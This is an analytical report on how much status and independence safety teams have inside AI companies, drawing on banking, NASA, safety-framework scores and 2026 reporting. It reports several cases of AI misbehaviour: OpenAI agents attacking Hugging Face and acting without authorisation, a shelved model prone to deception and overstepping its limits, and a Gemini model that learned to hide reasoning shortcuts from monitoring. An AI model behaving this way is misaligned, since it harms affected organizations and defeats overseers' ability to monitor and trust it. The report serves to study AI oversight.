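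According to a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell said that risk officers "rebranded themselves" as people who could increase profits. They cut banks' financial cushions and used derivatives to bring risk close to the permitted limit. If so, they gained influence partly by adopting the goals of the people they were meant to restrain.

The study has the same problem with cause and effect as Ellul and Yerramilli's. Banks that planned to buy more derivatives may have appointed risk officers to manage them, so the appointments need not have caused the purchases. The study also did not measure what risk officers reported. They may have sincerely but wrongly believed that the derivatives were safe, in which case they did not soften their reports. A direct test would compare a team's early drafts with its final reports before and after it gained a seat at launch meetings.

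Distance can also weaken a safety team, because people outside a decision may hear about it too late or not understand it well enough to object. Challenger's safety staff were not at the teleconference, while Columbia's were present but depended on the programme for money. The two accidents suggest that a safety team should take part in the discussion while someone outside the programme controls the team's budget and its members' careers.

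### Rank, independence or resources?

The evidence modestly favours independence over rank. A seat on the executive board made no difference to how banks fared in the crisis, and a senior title did not give NASA's safety chief control over safety work. The case for independence relies heavily on 13 banks and two disasters. It is at least consistent with the experience of Boeing, where in-house reviewers had formal authority but still faced pressure from managers who influenced their pay.

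The effect of resources is harder to judge because none of the bank studies measured the risk department's staffing or budget. They did measure the time and experience of the board's risk committee, and both seemed to help. NASA's history suggests that staffing matters too, but its safety offices lacked staff and independence at the same time, so it is unclear which shortage did more harm. Even an independent team might find few risks to report if it lacked staff or computing power.

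An AI company that wanted to act on this evidence could have its head of safety report to the board, and give the board control over her pay and her team's budget. The evidence gives less support to promoting her to the executive team while the chief executive still controls both. If the board meets only four times a year, it would also need to be reachable between meetings, because an evaluator might find a problem two days before a launch. At least one member would need to be able to understand the evaluator's result.

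## How much status do safety teams have inside AI companies?

AI companies rarely publish the kind of facts about their safety staff that American banks had to disclose about their risk officers. Outsiders have to infer a safety team's status from its size, its computing power, how long its members stay, whom it reports to, whether it can stop a release and whether it survives reorganizations. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, because several of its safety staff have left publicly and reporters have followed its reorganizations closely. Outsiders know much less about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but that doesn't mean safety teams there have more influence.

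### What companies promise in writing

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. They did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework scored 0% for not mentioning the subject, 50% for covering it with important gaps, and 100% for exemplary coverage. One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others checked all the scores.

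The twelve companies' median score for risk governance, which covers who decides, who can challenge the decision and who checks the work, was 20%. Their median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of them scored 0% on internal audit. The table shows the results for the five companies that Stelling and colleagues considered the leading developers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI | Meta | Google DeepMind |
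|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance overall | 49% | 35% | 16% | 15% | 12% |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| People whose role is to challenge management | 25% | 50% | 10% or less | 25% | 10% or less |
| Board committee that oversees risk | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Outside audit | 75% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

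A company that copied the other frameworks' best provision on each governance criterion would have scored 75%, so the low scores aren't due to a lack of examples.

On speak-up culture, Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90%, and Microsoft and xAI scored 75%. Anthropic promised anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and no contracts that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI scored 25% because it had a whistleblower policy but its framework included no promise not to retaliate. Most of the others scored 10% or less. (Stelling and colleagues count eight companies at that level, but their other figures leave room for only seven.) These promises mostly address the fear of speaking up, but G42 also promised to deal with reports promptly, which might encourage staff who think reporting is futile.

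All twelve companies scored 0% on letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised access, but access alone would not let an evaluator publish an unwelcome result.

The study scored written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. OpenAI scored 0% for having an executive risk officer, although it employed a head of safety systems at the time. A company could also score well for a badly designed process. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came second on governance, and Stelling and colleagues disclose this connection.

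xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while the study was under way, and their scores reflect the new versions. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and Google DeepMind stopped naming the three internal councils that had a role in its decisions. Anthropic's 49% is for a version from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026 and published a long explanation. The new version no longer commits Anthropic to pause unilaterally, so an Anthropic evaluator who wants to delay a launch may have to rely more on persuasion.

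### Reporting lines

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, OpenAI had now placed its safety organization under a research lead twice in less than two years.

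The new arrangement makes one executive responsible both for research and for checking what it produces. Limited evidence from banks and NASA suggests that a safety team does better when the people it checks don't control its budget or its members' careers. But evaluators who work closely with researchers may get a model sooner and understand it better. Jain's independence would depend on who sets Jain's pay and whether Jain can take a finding to the board without Glaese's approval, neither of which is clear from reports of the reorganization.

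In the version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, evaluation reports go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decision and share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Staff can anonymously tell the officer if they think the company has broken its policy, and complaints about the officer can go to the board. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer's job is to make decisions or to challenge them. An officer who approves launches faces the same conflict as a bank's risk officer who votes on loans.

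The other three companies disclose less. Google DeepMind's framework now refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Meta's mentions a leadership team that takes part in decisions. xAI scored 75% for speak-up culture but 0% for regular reporting of risks to senior managers and the board. xAI therefore promises in writing to protect employees who expose misconduct, but its framework provides no clear way to report ordinary test results to senior managers or the board.

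### Who can stop a launch

The power to stop a launch mostly belongs to senior executives. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees, reviews test results and recommends what to do, but the company's leaders make the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee oversees their decisions, and the board can reverse them. Meta promises to stop development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on its list. xAI says it "may" shut down a dangerous system.

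A team without a veto can still have what Aghion and Tirole call real authority if executives usually follow its advice. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to release it in October. Jain said the model had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its limits in pursuit of a task.

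In this case, bad results evidently reached people who could act on them, and the company told the public. This is the best sign so far that a safety team's findings can stop a major release. But one cancelled launch doesn't show how often executives overrule such findings, and OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer. Public attention to AI risk had also surged earlier in September, and the heads of leading companies had called for a slowdown, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The same test results might have had less influence a year earlier. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

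### Computing power and headcount

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-documented case of a company failing to give a safety team the resources it had promised. OpenAI set up the team in mid-2023, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team got only about 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation.

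The size of the shortfall depends on what OpenAI meant by its promise. If it meant 20% of that capacity throughout the four years, the team got between a twentieth and a tenth of the promised amount. If it meant a total to be used over four years, an even pace would have given the team about 4% in its roughly ten months, and it got a quarter to a half of that. Both calculations assume that the 1–2% and the 20% are shares of the same total. If the 1–2% is a share of OpenAI's later, larger capacity, the shortfall was smaller.

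In May 2024, Leike and Sutskever announced within days of each other that they were leaving. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", while Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later told the *New Yorker* that he did not feel in tune with much of traditional AI safety work. He added that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew.

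Comparable figures for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't seem to be public. Anthropic's framework made the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for allocating "sufficient resources" but didn't specify an amount. Even a known percentage would be hard to interpret, because testing a model usually takes far less computing power than training one. A 2% share could be generous for a team of evaluators but far too little for a team that needs to train its own models. It would be more useful to know how often a team asks for computing power and does not get it.

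Headcount is no easier to compare, because each company decides who counts as safety staff. A researcher who makes a model follow instructions more reliably is doing safety work but also improving the product. Safety staff can also lose influence without any change in headcount, for example if the company splits up their team and moves them to other teams.

### Reorganizations and turnover

OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause a catastrophe, may be a case of this. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* (2025) traces its early history. OpenAI set up the team in December 2023 and moved its head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning the following July. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down after about eight months and became what he called an "intern" on a healthcare project. OpenAI said that Candela was excited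 about his new work and would probably still have some part in preparedness. The company had put the Safety Advisory Group in charge of safety governance and spread preparedness work over several teams.

A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had once been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Another former employee could never tell what OpenAI had promised on safety or who was working on it.

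In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that in both accounts, senior staff in existing teams now handle areas such as biological and cyber risk. The newspaper and OpenAI disagree about whether this amounts to disbanding the team.

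Nobody appears to have lost a job, so a count of safety staff would not have shown the change, but it could still affect what gets reported. A specialist who works alongside the people building a model may hear about problems sooner. But an evaluator who finds an odd result that doesn't clearly fall under cyber risk or self-improvement may be less sure whom to tell, and each specialist may assume someone else is dealing with it. Outsiders can't tell whether Jain's oversight prevents this.

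OpenAI also broke up a team that worked on readiness for more advanced AI after its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024. Brundage said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish. If a company restricts what a senior adviser can publish, junior evaluators may doubt they could publish a finding that makes the company look bad.

These changes may not reflect low status, since fast-growing companies reorganize all kinds of teams. Showing that OpenAI treats safety worse would require comparing how often it breaks up safety teams with how often it breaks up product or research teams of similar size. Lists of departures also lack a baseline. A company that loses 10 of its 200 safety staff in a year has lower turnover than one that loses 5 of 20, but it may generate twice as many news stories. Without headcounts, outsiders can't calculate turnover rates for any of these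 companies.

People also move between AI companies. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led its alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024. By February 2025 he had left to join a new company, so he counts as a departure from both.

Interviews with earlier ethics staff suggest why reorganizations matter. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) describes technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They lost relationships and knowledge they had relied on each time their company reorganized. They also struggled to get attention when everyone else was working towards a product launch, and took personal risks when they raised problems. Practitioners interviewed for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* often described companies that acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press. In 2023, David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people who work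 on software and interviewed 21, and found that even relatively powerful engineers often lacked the power to resolve their ethical concerns.

All three studies are partly out of date. They mainly cover problems such as unfair or intrusive products, in workplaces that mostly had no frontier safety framework or committee to review dangerous capabilities. There seems to be no similar study of the people who test today's most capable models. Researchers could ask these evaluators what happened to the last worrying result they found, which would reveal more about their status than their job titles do.

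### Why people who leave are a selected sample

Much of what the public knows about life inside AI companies comes from people who have quit. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he argued that their safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, though he did not call it fake. He also argued that staff saw the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model, and not on a safety team, so his resignation is at best indirect evidence of how Anthropic treats its safety staff.

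People who leave and speak out differ from those who stay, so their statements can misrepresent how safety staff as a whole feel. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff, of whom 20 think managers ignore them and 80 are content. Over a year, 10 of the unhappy staff and 8 of the content staff leave. Five of the unhappy leavers criticise the company publicly, and one of the content leavers praises it. Five of the six public statements are then critical, although only a fifth of the staff were unhappy.

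If 60 of the 100 had been unhappy and everything else worked the same way, the public would have heard from about 15 critics and at most one defender. In both cases nearly all the statements are critical, so a reader could not easily tell a company with a discontented minority from one where most of the staff feel ignored. The number of critics triples, but that increase is hard to interpret without knowing how many people work at the company and how many leave.

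The sample can also be biased the other way. People who leave may keep quiet if they have signed an agreement not to criticise the company, still own its shares or hope to work in the industry again. Those who stay are a selected group too, since they may be more optimistic than their former colleagues or have more to lose. Coxon described a third possibility, that people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as they can.

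Testimony from current staff can help correct for this. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that important employees still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning, which had not happened after earlier resignations of this kind. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

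Hubinger presumably doesn't expect Anthropic to punish him for writing that in public, which suggests that at least one senior member of its safety staff feels free to speak. It is weaker evidence that a junior evaluator would feel the same. Hubinger was also making a general forecast, and a warning about a particular model two days before its launch would hurt the company much more.

Former employees' accounts are most useful when they include facts that others can check. Leike and Sutskever led the same team at OpenAI and left in the same week, but gave very different impressions of the company, so their opinions can't establish how much status the team had. The team's share of computing power is better evidence, because OpenAI has records of it and could publish the figure if the reports are wrong.

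### Leaving or staying

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter to researchers at the leading AI companies, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026). He argued that safety work inside the companies was not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, partly because it can conflict with the aim of releasing the next model. He conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer AI, and he wrote in the letter that groups like his needed more people. He therefore had an interest in persuading researchers to leave, though this doesn't make his argument wrong.

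David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had quit shortly before, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that many former colleagues were terrified by the systems they were building but felt trapped, because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. Benton wants companies to tell the public more about near misses and to submit to independent assessments, since a company could now lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing.

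The main reporting argument for evaluators to stay is that outsiders can learn of a finding only if someone inside the company runs the test and recognises what the result means. If the evaluators most likely to investigate three odd runs in forty all resign, the company will find fewer problems, and its system cards may look no different. Outside evaluators can do only part of this work. They depend on the company for access, and none of the twelve frameworks protects their freedom to report what they find.

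The main argument for leaving is that former staff can say things in public that they could not say inside the company, or that nobody there would act on. Coxon's post drew more attention to AI risk than most system cards do. But a resignation can draw that attention only once, and the person who resigns stops learning about new models.

Which consideration matters more depends partly on whether executives act on what safety staff tell them. If they usually do, as they apparently did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the company's decisions get worse each time a careful evaluator leaves. If they usually don't, staying achieves little and may reassure the public without good reason. The case for staying seems strongest for evaluators who see results that nobody outside the company can see, and weakest for people like Coxon, whose work mainly made models more capable.

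Departures could raise the status of those who remain, because a company that has trouble replacing its evaluators has more reason to listen to the ones it still has. This would be most likely where a launch needs the safety team's approval. OpenAI's leaders can decide on a launch without the Safety Advisory Group, so they could also respond to many resignations by releasing models with less review.

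## Does a safety team's status change what evaluations find and what system cards say?

A rushed test that finds no problems is weak evidence that a model is safe. Researchers have shown how much a result can depend on time, access and the design of the test. A safety team's status could affect all three, but no study found so far isolates status as the cause of a weak test or a report with little detail.

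### Why a quick test can miss a behaviour

Suppose a model shows a dangerous behaviour in 5% of attempts to provoke it. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail to produce it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For a hundred attempts, the chance is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The table gives this chance for rarer and more common behaviours as well.

| Attempts | Appears in 1% of attempts | Appears in 5% | Appears in 20% |
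|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 11% |
| 40 | 67% | 13% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |

Effort can partly make up for a lack of time. Evaluators can work harder on "elicitation", which means drawing out what a model can do, for example by trying different prompts or giving it better tools. If better elicitation raised the chance of catching a behaviour from 5% to 20% per attempt, ten attempts would be about as likely to catch it as 44 of the original ones. An evaluator who expects the launch to go ahead whatever the evaluation finds has less reason to do this work.

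A clean result should also change an evaluator's mind more when it comes from more attempts. If she starts with a 50% estimate that the model has a behaviour that appears in 5% of attempts, ten clean attempts should lower her estimate only to 0.599 / (0.599 + 1), or about 37%, while a hundred should lower it to about 0.6%.

If the evaluator who saw three odd runs in forty had done only ten, she would have had a 46% chance of seeing nothing odd, assuming a true rate of 7.5%. She would then have had nothing to escalate, no matter how much her colleagues respected her.

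These figures hold only if the attempts are independent. A hundred attempts with nearly the same prompt may all fail for the same reason, so an evaluator also needs time to think of different approaches.

### Days and access

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) note in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that companies sometimes test models under significant time constraints before release. They cite a 2025 *Financial Times* article headlined "OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time".

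Outside evaluators often have very little time to test a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed what companies and evaluators had published about their arrangements. Evaluators' access before release ranged from none to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix faults in those tests and run them again.

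Most outside evaluators get "black-box" access: they can question a model and read its answers but not examine or alter its internal workings. Those who have to wait for the public release are worse off, because the product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do and usage limits may prevent enough attempts for a reliable result. Charnock and colleagues see some improvement, as a few recent evaluations lasted longer and let outsiders read the model's written reasoning.

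Better access can also prevent false alarms, because evaluators can rerun a worrying test and check whether a fault in the setup caused the result. Product managers who want to launch on time therefore also have a reason to give evaluators a few more days.

Companies have reasons to limit access that are unrelated to status. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or details of the safeguards, and employees have to supervise the evaluation, which might delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with methods from other industries, such as a dedicated liaison and accounts that expire automatically. If a company gives outside evaluators four days, the reason may be low regard for them or a lack of employees free to help.

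An in-house team may get the model sooner and see more of it, but engineers may keep training the model after the team has tested it, so a clean result may not hold for the version the company releases. A respected team could probably insist on a retest more easily than one that managers regard as an obstacle.

### What three detailed reports left out

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposed a standard list of details that companies should report about their tests for dangerous capabilities, to help outsiders judge those tests. Its first version covers benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) on chemical and biological weapons risks. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who all helped write the standard, then applied it to the safety reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports dated from spring 2025, before the standard existed.

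Of the 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one company on at least one test, and no company met the other seven. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 criteria on any one test, and Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another. The scores involved some judgment, so the researchers discussed each one as a group and invited the companies' safety teams to object.

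A test's design can affect whether it detects progress between models. The Virology Capabilities Test asks a model to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version had probably reached its ceiling.

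SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder version after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it. The case shows that someone has to ask whether a reassuring result comes from the model or from the test, not that anyone hid an improvement or overruled an evaluator. An evaluator may be reluctant to raise that question two days before a launch if she expects it to annoy her colleagues.

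The choice of comparison can matter just as much. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved somewhat on each test. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The virology comparison favoured the model because the experts had taken the harder version of the test. A score below expert level can help rule out a danger, so readers could learn much more about risk from the comparison with experts.

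None of the three companies stated concretely which combination of results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how they combined, and OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally. A junior evaluator could cite a threshold set before the test, much as a mechanic can cite the manual.

But setting a threshold in advance is difficult. Reed and colleagues accept that evaluators may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together while the science is young. They suggest publishing in advance which results would indicate a higher risk, without promising to follow those criteria mechanically.

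Two other items in the standard cover how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed about what the results meant. These would be especially useful for studying status because they would let a reader at least distinguish a finding that everyone accepted from one that the company settled quickly over an evaluator's objections.

### Thin cards and missing cards

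Reed and colleagues examined companies that were among the most open in the industry. Some other companies had published no safety report for their flagship models, or too little about chemical and biological risks to allow a comparison. xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card was therefore not the only such lapse.

Wider surveys have found that companies describe their technology more consistently than its dangers. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that technical categories appeared in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

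*Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, looked at the public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. Of the systems with a card, only OpenAI's two Sora models had sections devoted to child safety. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card.

The same paper warns that missing documents do not prove that safeguards are missing. A company may test carefully and publish little. A full card can also mislead, because a company could rush through a test of only ten attempts and still answer every checklist question about it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which organizes published test results into a common format, deliberately does not judge whether a score is good enough for a safe release. Completeness scores are better evidence about the last steps, writing and publishing, than about how thoroughly a company looked for risks.

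### Who edits the text

Little is known about how companies edit their system cards, because they do not publish the drafts. A former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) that people who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI had felt a "chilling effect". He also said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

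Kokotajlo was describing research papers, and the rules for system cards may have been different. If communications staff can cut a paragraph that the evaluator cannot restore, their relative standing affects what the public reads. But an editor may also cut a paragraph because it is confusing or wrong, so anyone comparing the drafts with the final card would also need a record of the reasons for the cuts.

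### David Robinson's account

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models and helped draft its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. On 3 October 2026, after three and a half years at the company, he announced his resignation in an *Atlantic* essay titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" (Reuters, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, 2026).

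Robinson described his colleagues as smart, hard-working and trying to make good choices, but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and was not taking as much care as he thought it needed to. The twelve launches during his three and a half years there average one every three and a half months.

He traced the problem to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He argued that this method had helped OpenAI thrive but "guarantees periodic failures", and that those failures grow as systems become more capable. As evidence, he cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and the company's continuing discoveries of other unauthorised activity by its agents.

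Robinson wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He wrote that in his time at OpenAI he had never met a colleague who had experience keeping aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe, or helping the financial system grow without collapsing. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as Constantin reported. He also called the industry's measures of how well AI systems match human values "coarse".

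He considered whether he should have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026, quoting TechCrunch's report of the essay). He concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come partly from outside the company.

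OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," he said. OpenAI was also strengthening security in its research and testing environments, training models to complete tasks responsibly, working more with outside evaluators, and improving live monitoring to catch worrying behaviour earlier in training.

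OpenAI had just cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on its own safety tests, which gives this reply some support. More outside evaluation could also help, if the evaluators get enough time. But Pusateri's statement did not address the complaints that staff were too busy to rethink how they worked and that the company lacked people from industries with long experience preventing disasters.

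Robinson's account points to a shortage of time and expertise more clearly than to a lack of respect for safety staff. None of the news reports quotes him as saying that managers buried a finding or softened one of his safety reports. But how fast a company launches models is a decision, and Robinson, the lead author of its safety reports and by his own account one of its longest-serving employees, did not feel able to change it. Similarly, Ed Pierson's seniority at Boeing did not give him enough influence to slow the production line.

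This account comes from one person who left unhappy. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but wrote that the decision to speak out was his alone. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) placed him in "a growing chorus" of employees with similar warnings, so his concerns are not unusual among those who speak out. OpenAI could help settle the matter by publishing how many days its evaluators had with each of the 12 models.

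### Embarrassing findings that companies did publish

Companies publish some information that does not flatter them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 covered tests of deception and of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Anthropic's reporting on Claude 4.5 included investigations of reward hacking, or finding ways to score well on a task without doing it properly. *AI Transparency Atlas* describes these as the most extensive safety evaluations and the most detailed system-level reporting among the five leading developers it reviewed.

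In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* even disclosed one of the company's own mistakes. During a training run, Google had accidentally penalised a model for writing about shortcuts in its reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, apparently because the penalty had trained it not to mention them.

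Somebody at Google noticed that the apparent improvement was false, and the company agreed to publish the finding. This suggests that companies do sometimes publish bad news. However, Google used the episode to explain why it normally avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, so publishing it also supported the company's existing policy. A finding that threatened a launch two days away would be a harder test of Google's candour.

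### Other reasons for a thin report

Competition can shorten testing even where everyone respects the safety team. If a rival is about to launch, managers may cut the schedule for engineers, lawyers and evaluators alike. The safety team's status may then affect how much of the cut falls on testing. For example, if managers take ten days out of a schedule, a team with influence might lose two days of testing and one without it might lose eight. Competition and low status would then both be causes of the shorter testing, and a study of only one would give the wrong answer.

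Lawyers may advise a company not to publish a detailed description of a danger, because someone could later quote it in court. There is little evidence on how often lawyers cut text from system cards.

Security is a better-documented reason. Test questions about biological weapons might help an attacker, and details of how evaluators drew out a model's abilities could be commercially valuable. Published questions may also end up in the training data of later models, which would make the test useless. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one redacted example and giving the full details to an independent reviewer, who could publicly vouch for the test.

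Secrecy explains some omissions better than others. Google DeepMind left out human scores for the virology test, but OpenAI and Anthropic both reported them. Google DeepMind gave a margin of error for its virology results, which the other two did not. If security had ruled out these details, all three companies would probably have left them out. Haste, habit or lack of interest seems more likely, and a more influential safety team might have been able to correct any of these.

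Immature methods best explain some of the other gaps. Evaluators who do not yet know how to combine a dozen imperfect tests cannot honestly state a precise rule for doing so. If this were the main problem, reports should improve as the science does, whatever happens to safety teams' status. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time, which fits this explanation, but growing pressure from governments and the public could also account for it.

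### A comparison that could isolate status

Comparing companies as they are cannot separate these explanations. Of the three companies in Reed and colleagues' study, Google DeepMind had the lowest SaferAI governance score and met the fewest criteria, but the companies differ in too many other ways for this to mean much.

An experiment could vary the teams' status while holding the models and resources constant. An independent group would hide 100 known behaviours in test models, each appearing at a known rate, and give the same models to many small teams of evaluators. All the teams would get the same time, computing power and access, and none could block the simulated launch. The researchers would then introduce a random half of the teams to the product managers as respected experts whose past warnings had proved right, and the other half as a new support group.

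Suppose the respected teams found 60 of the behaviours on average, and 50 of those got into the final system card. If the other teams also found 60 but only 30 got into the card, status would have affected what people passed on or published. If the other teams found 48 and 40 got into the card, the share published would still be five in six, and status would have affected how well they searched. The researchers could also keep every draft to see whether the evaluators or someone else softened the findings.

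A simulated launch has no customers or billions of dollars at stake, so it might understate the pressure at a real company. Researchers could also study real reorganizations. Gizmodo lists several at OpenAI, including the end of the Superalignment team in 2024 and of the Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Reviewers who did not know the dates could score OpenAI's system cards from before and after each change, and researchers could then compare the trend with scores at companies that had not reorganized. If OpenAI's average score fell from 60% to 50% while the others' rose from 55% to 60%, the estimated effect would be a drop of 15 percentage points.

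This would work only for changes that affected the people who test models and write the cards. Superalignment mainly did long-term research, so breaking it up might have had little effect on launch reports. The reported changes to the Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 would be a better case, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that same month. The attack might have made the company's next system cards more detailed, even if its evaluators had lost influence.

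## What happened to warnings and incident reports at AI companies in 2026?

System cards rarely show who inside a company knew about a problem, or when. More tends to come out after an incident, because the people affected ask questions and reporters look for documents. In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had acted without permission on other organizations' computer systems. The fullest record is about OpenAI, as it is for the status of safety teams.

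### A warning about monitoring

Months before the most serious of these incidents, two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries part of the *New York Times* article that revealed the exchange on 29 September. The exchange is well documented because the *Times* had seen the messages, but the claim that OpenAI added no safeguards afterwards comes from the employees.

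These two employees took a clear concern to people who could act on it, so neither fear nor a sense of futility kept them quiet. The warning reached those people but still failed. Published accounts do not give the employees' rank or team, so outsiders cannot tell whether executives would have answered a more senior person differently. The reported reply was about the schedule, not about whether the employees were right. As with Ed Pierson's warning at Boeing, the disruption that acting on the warning would have caused may have mattered more than who gave it.

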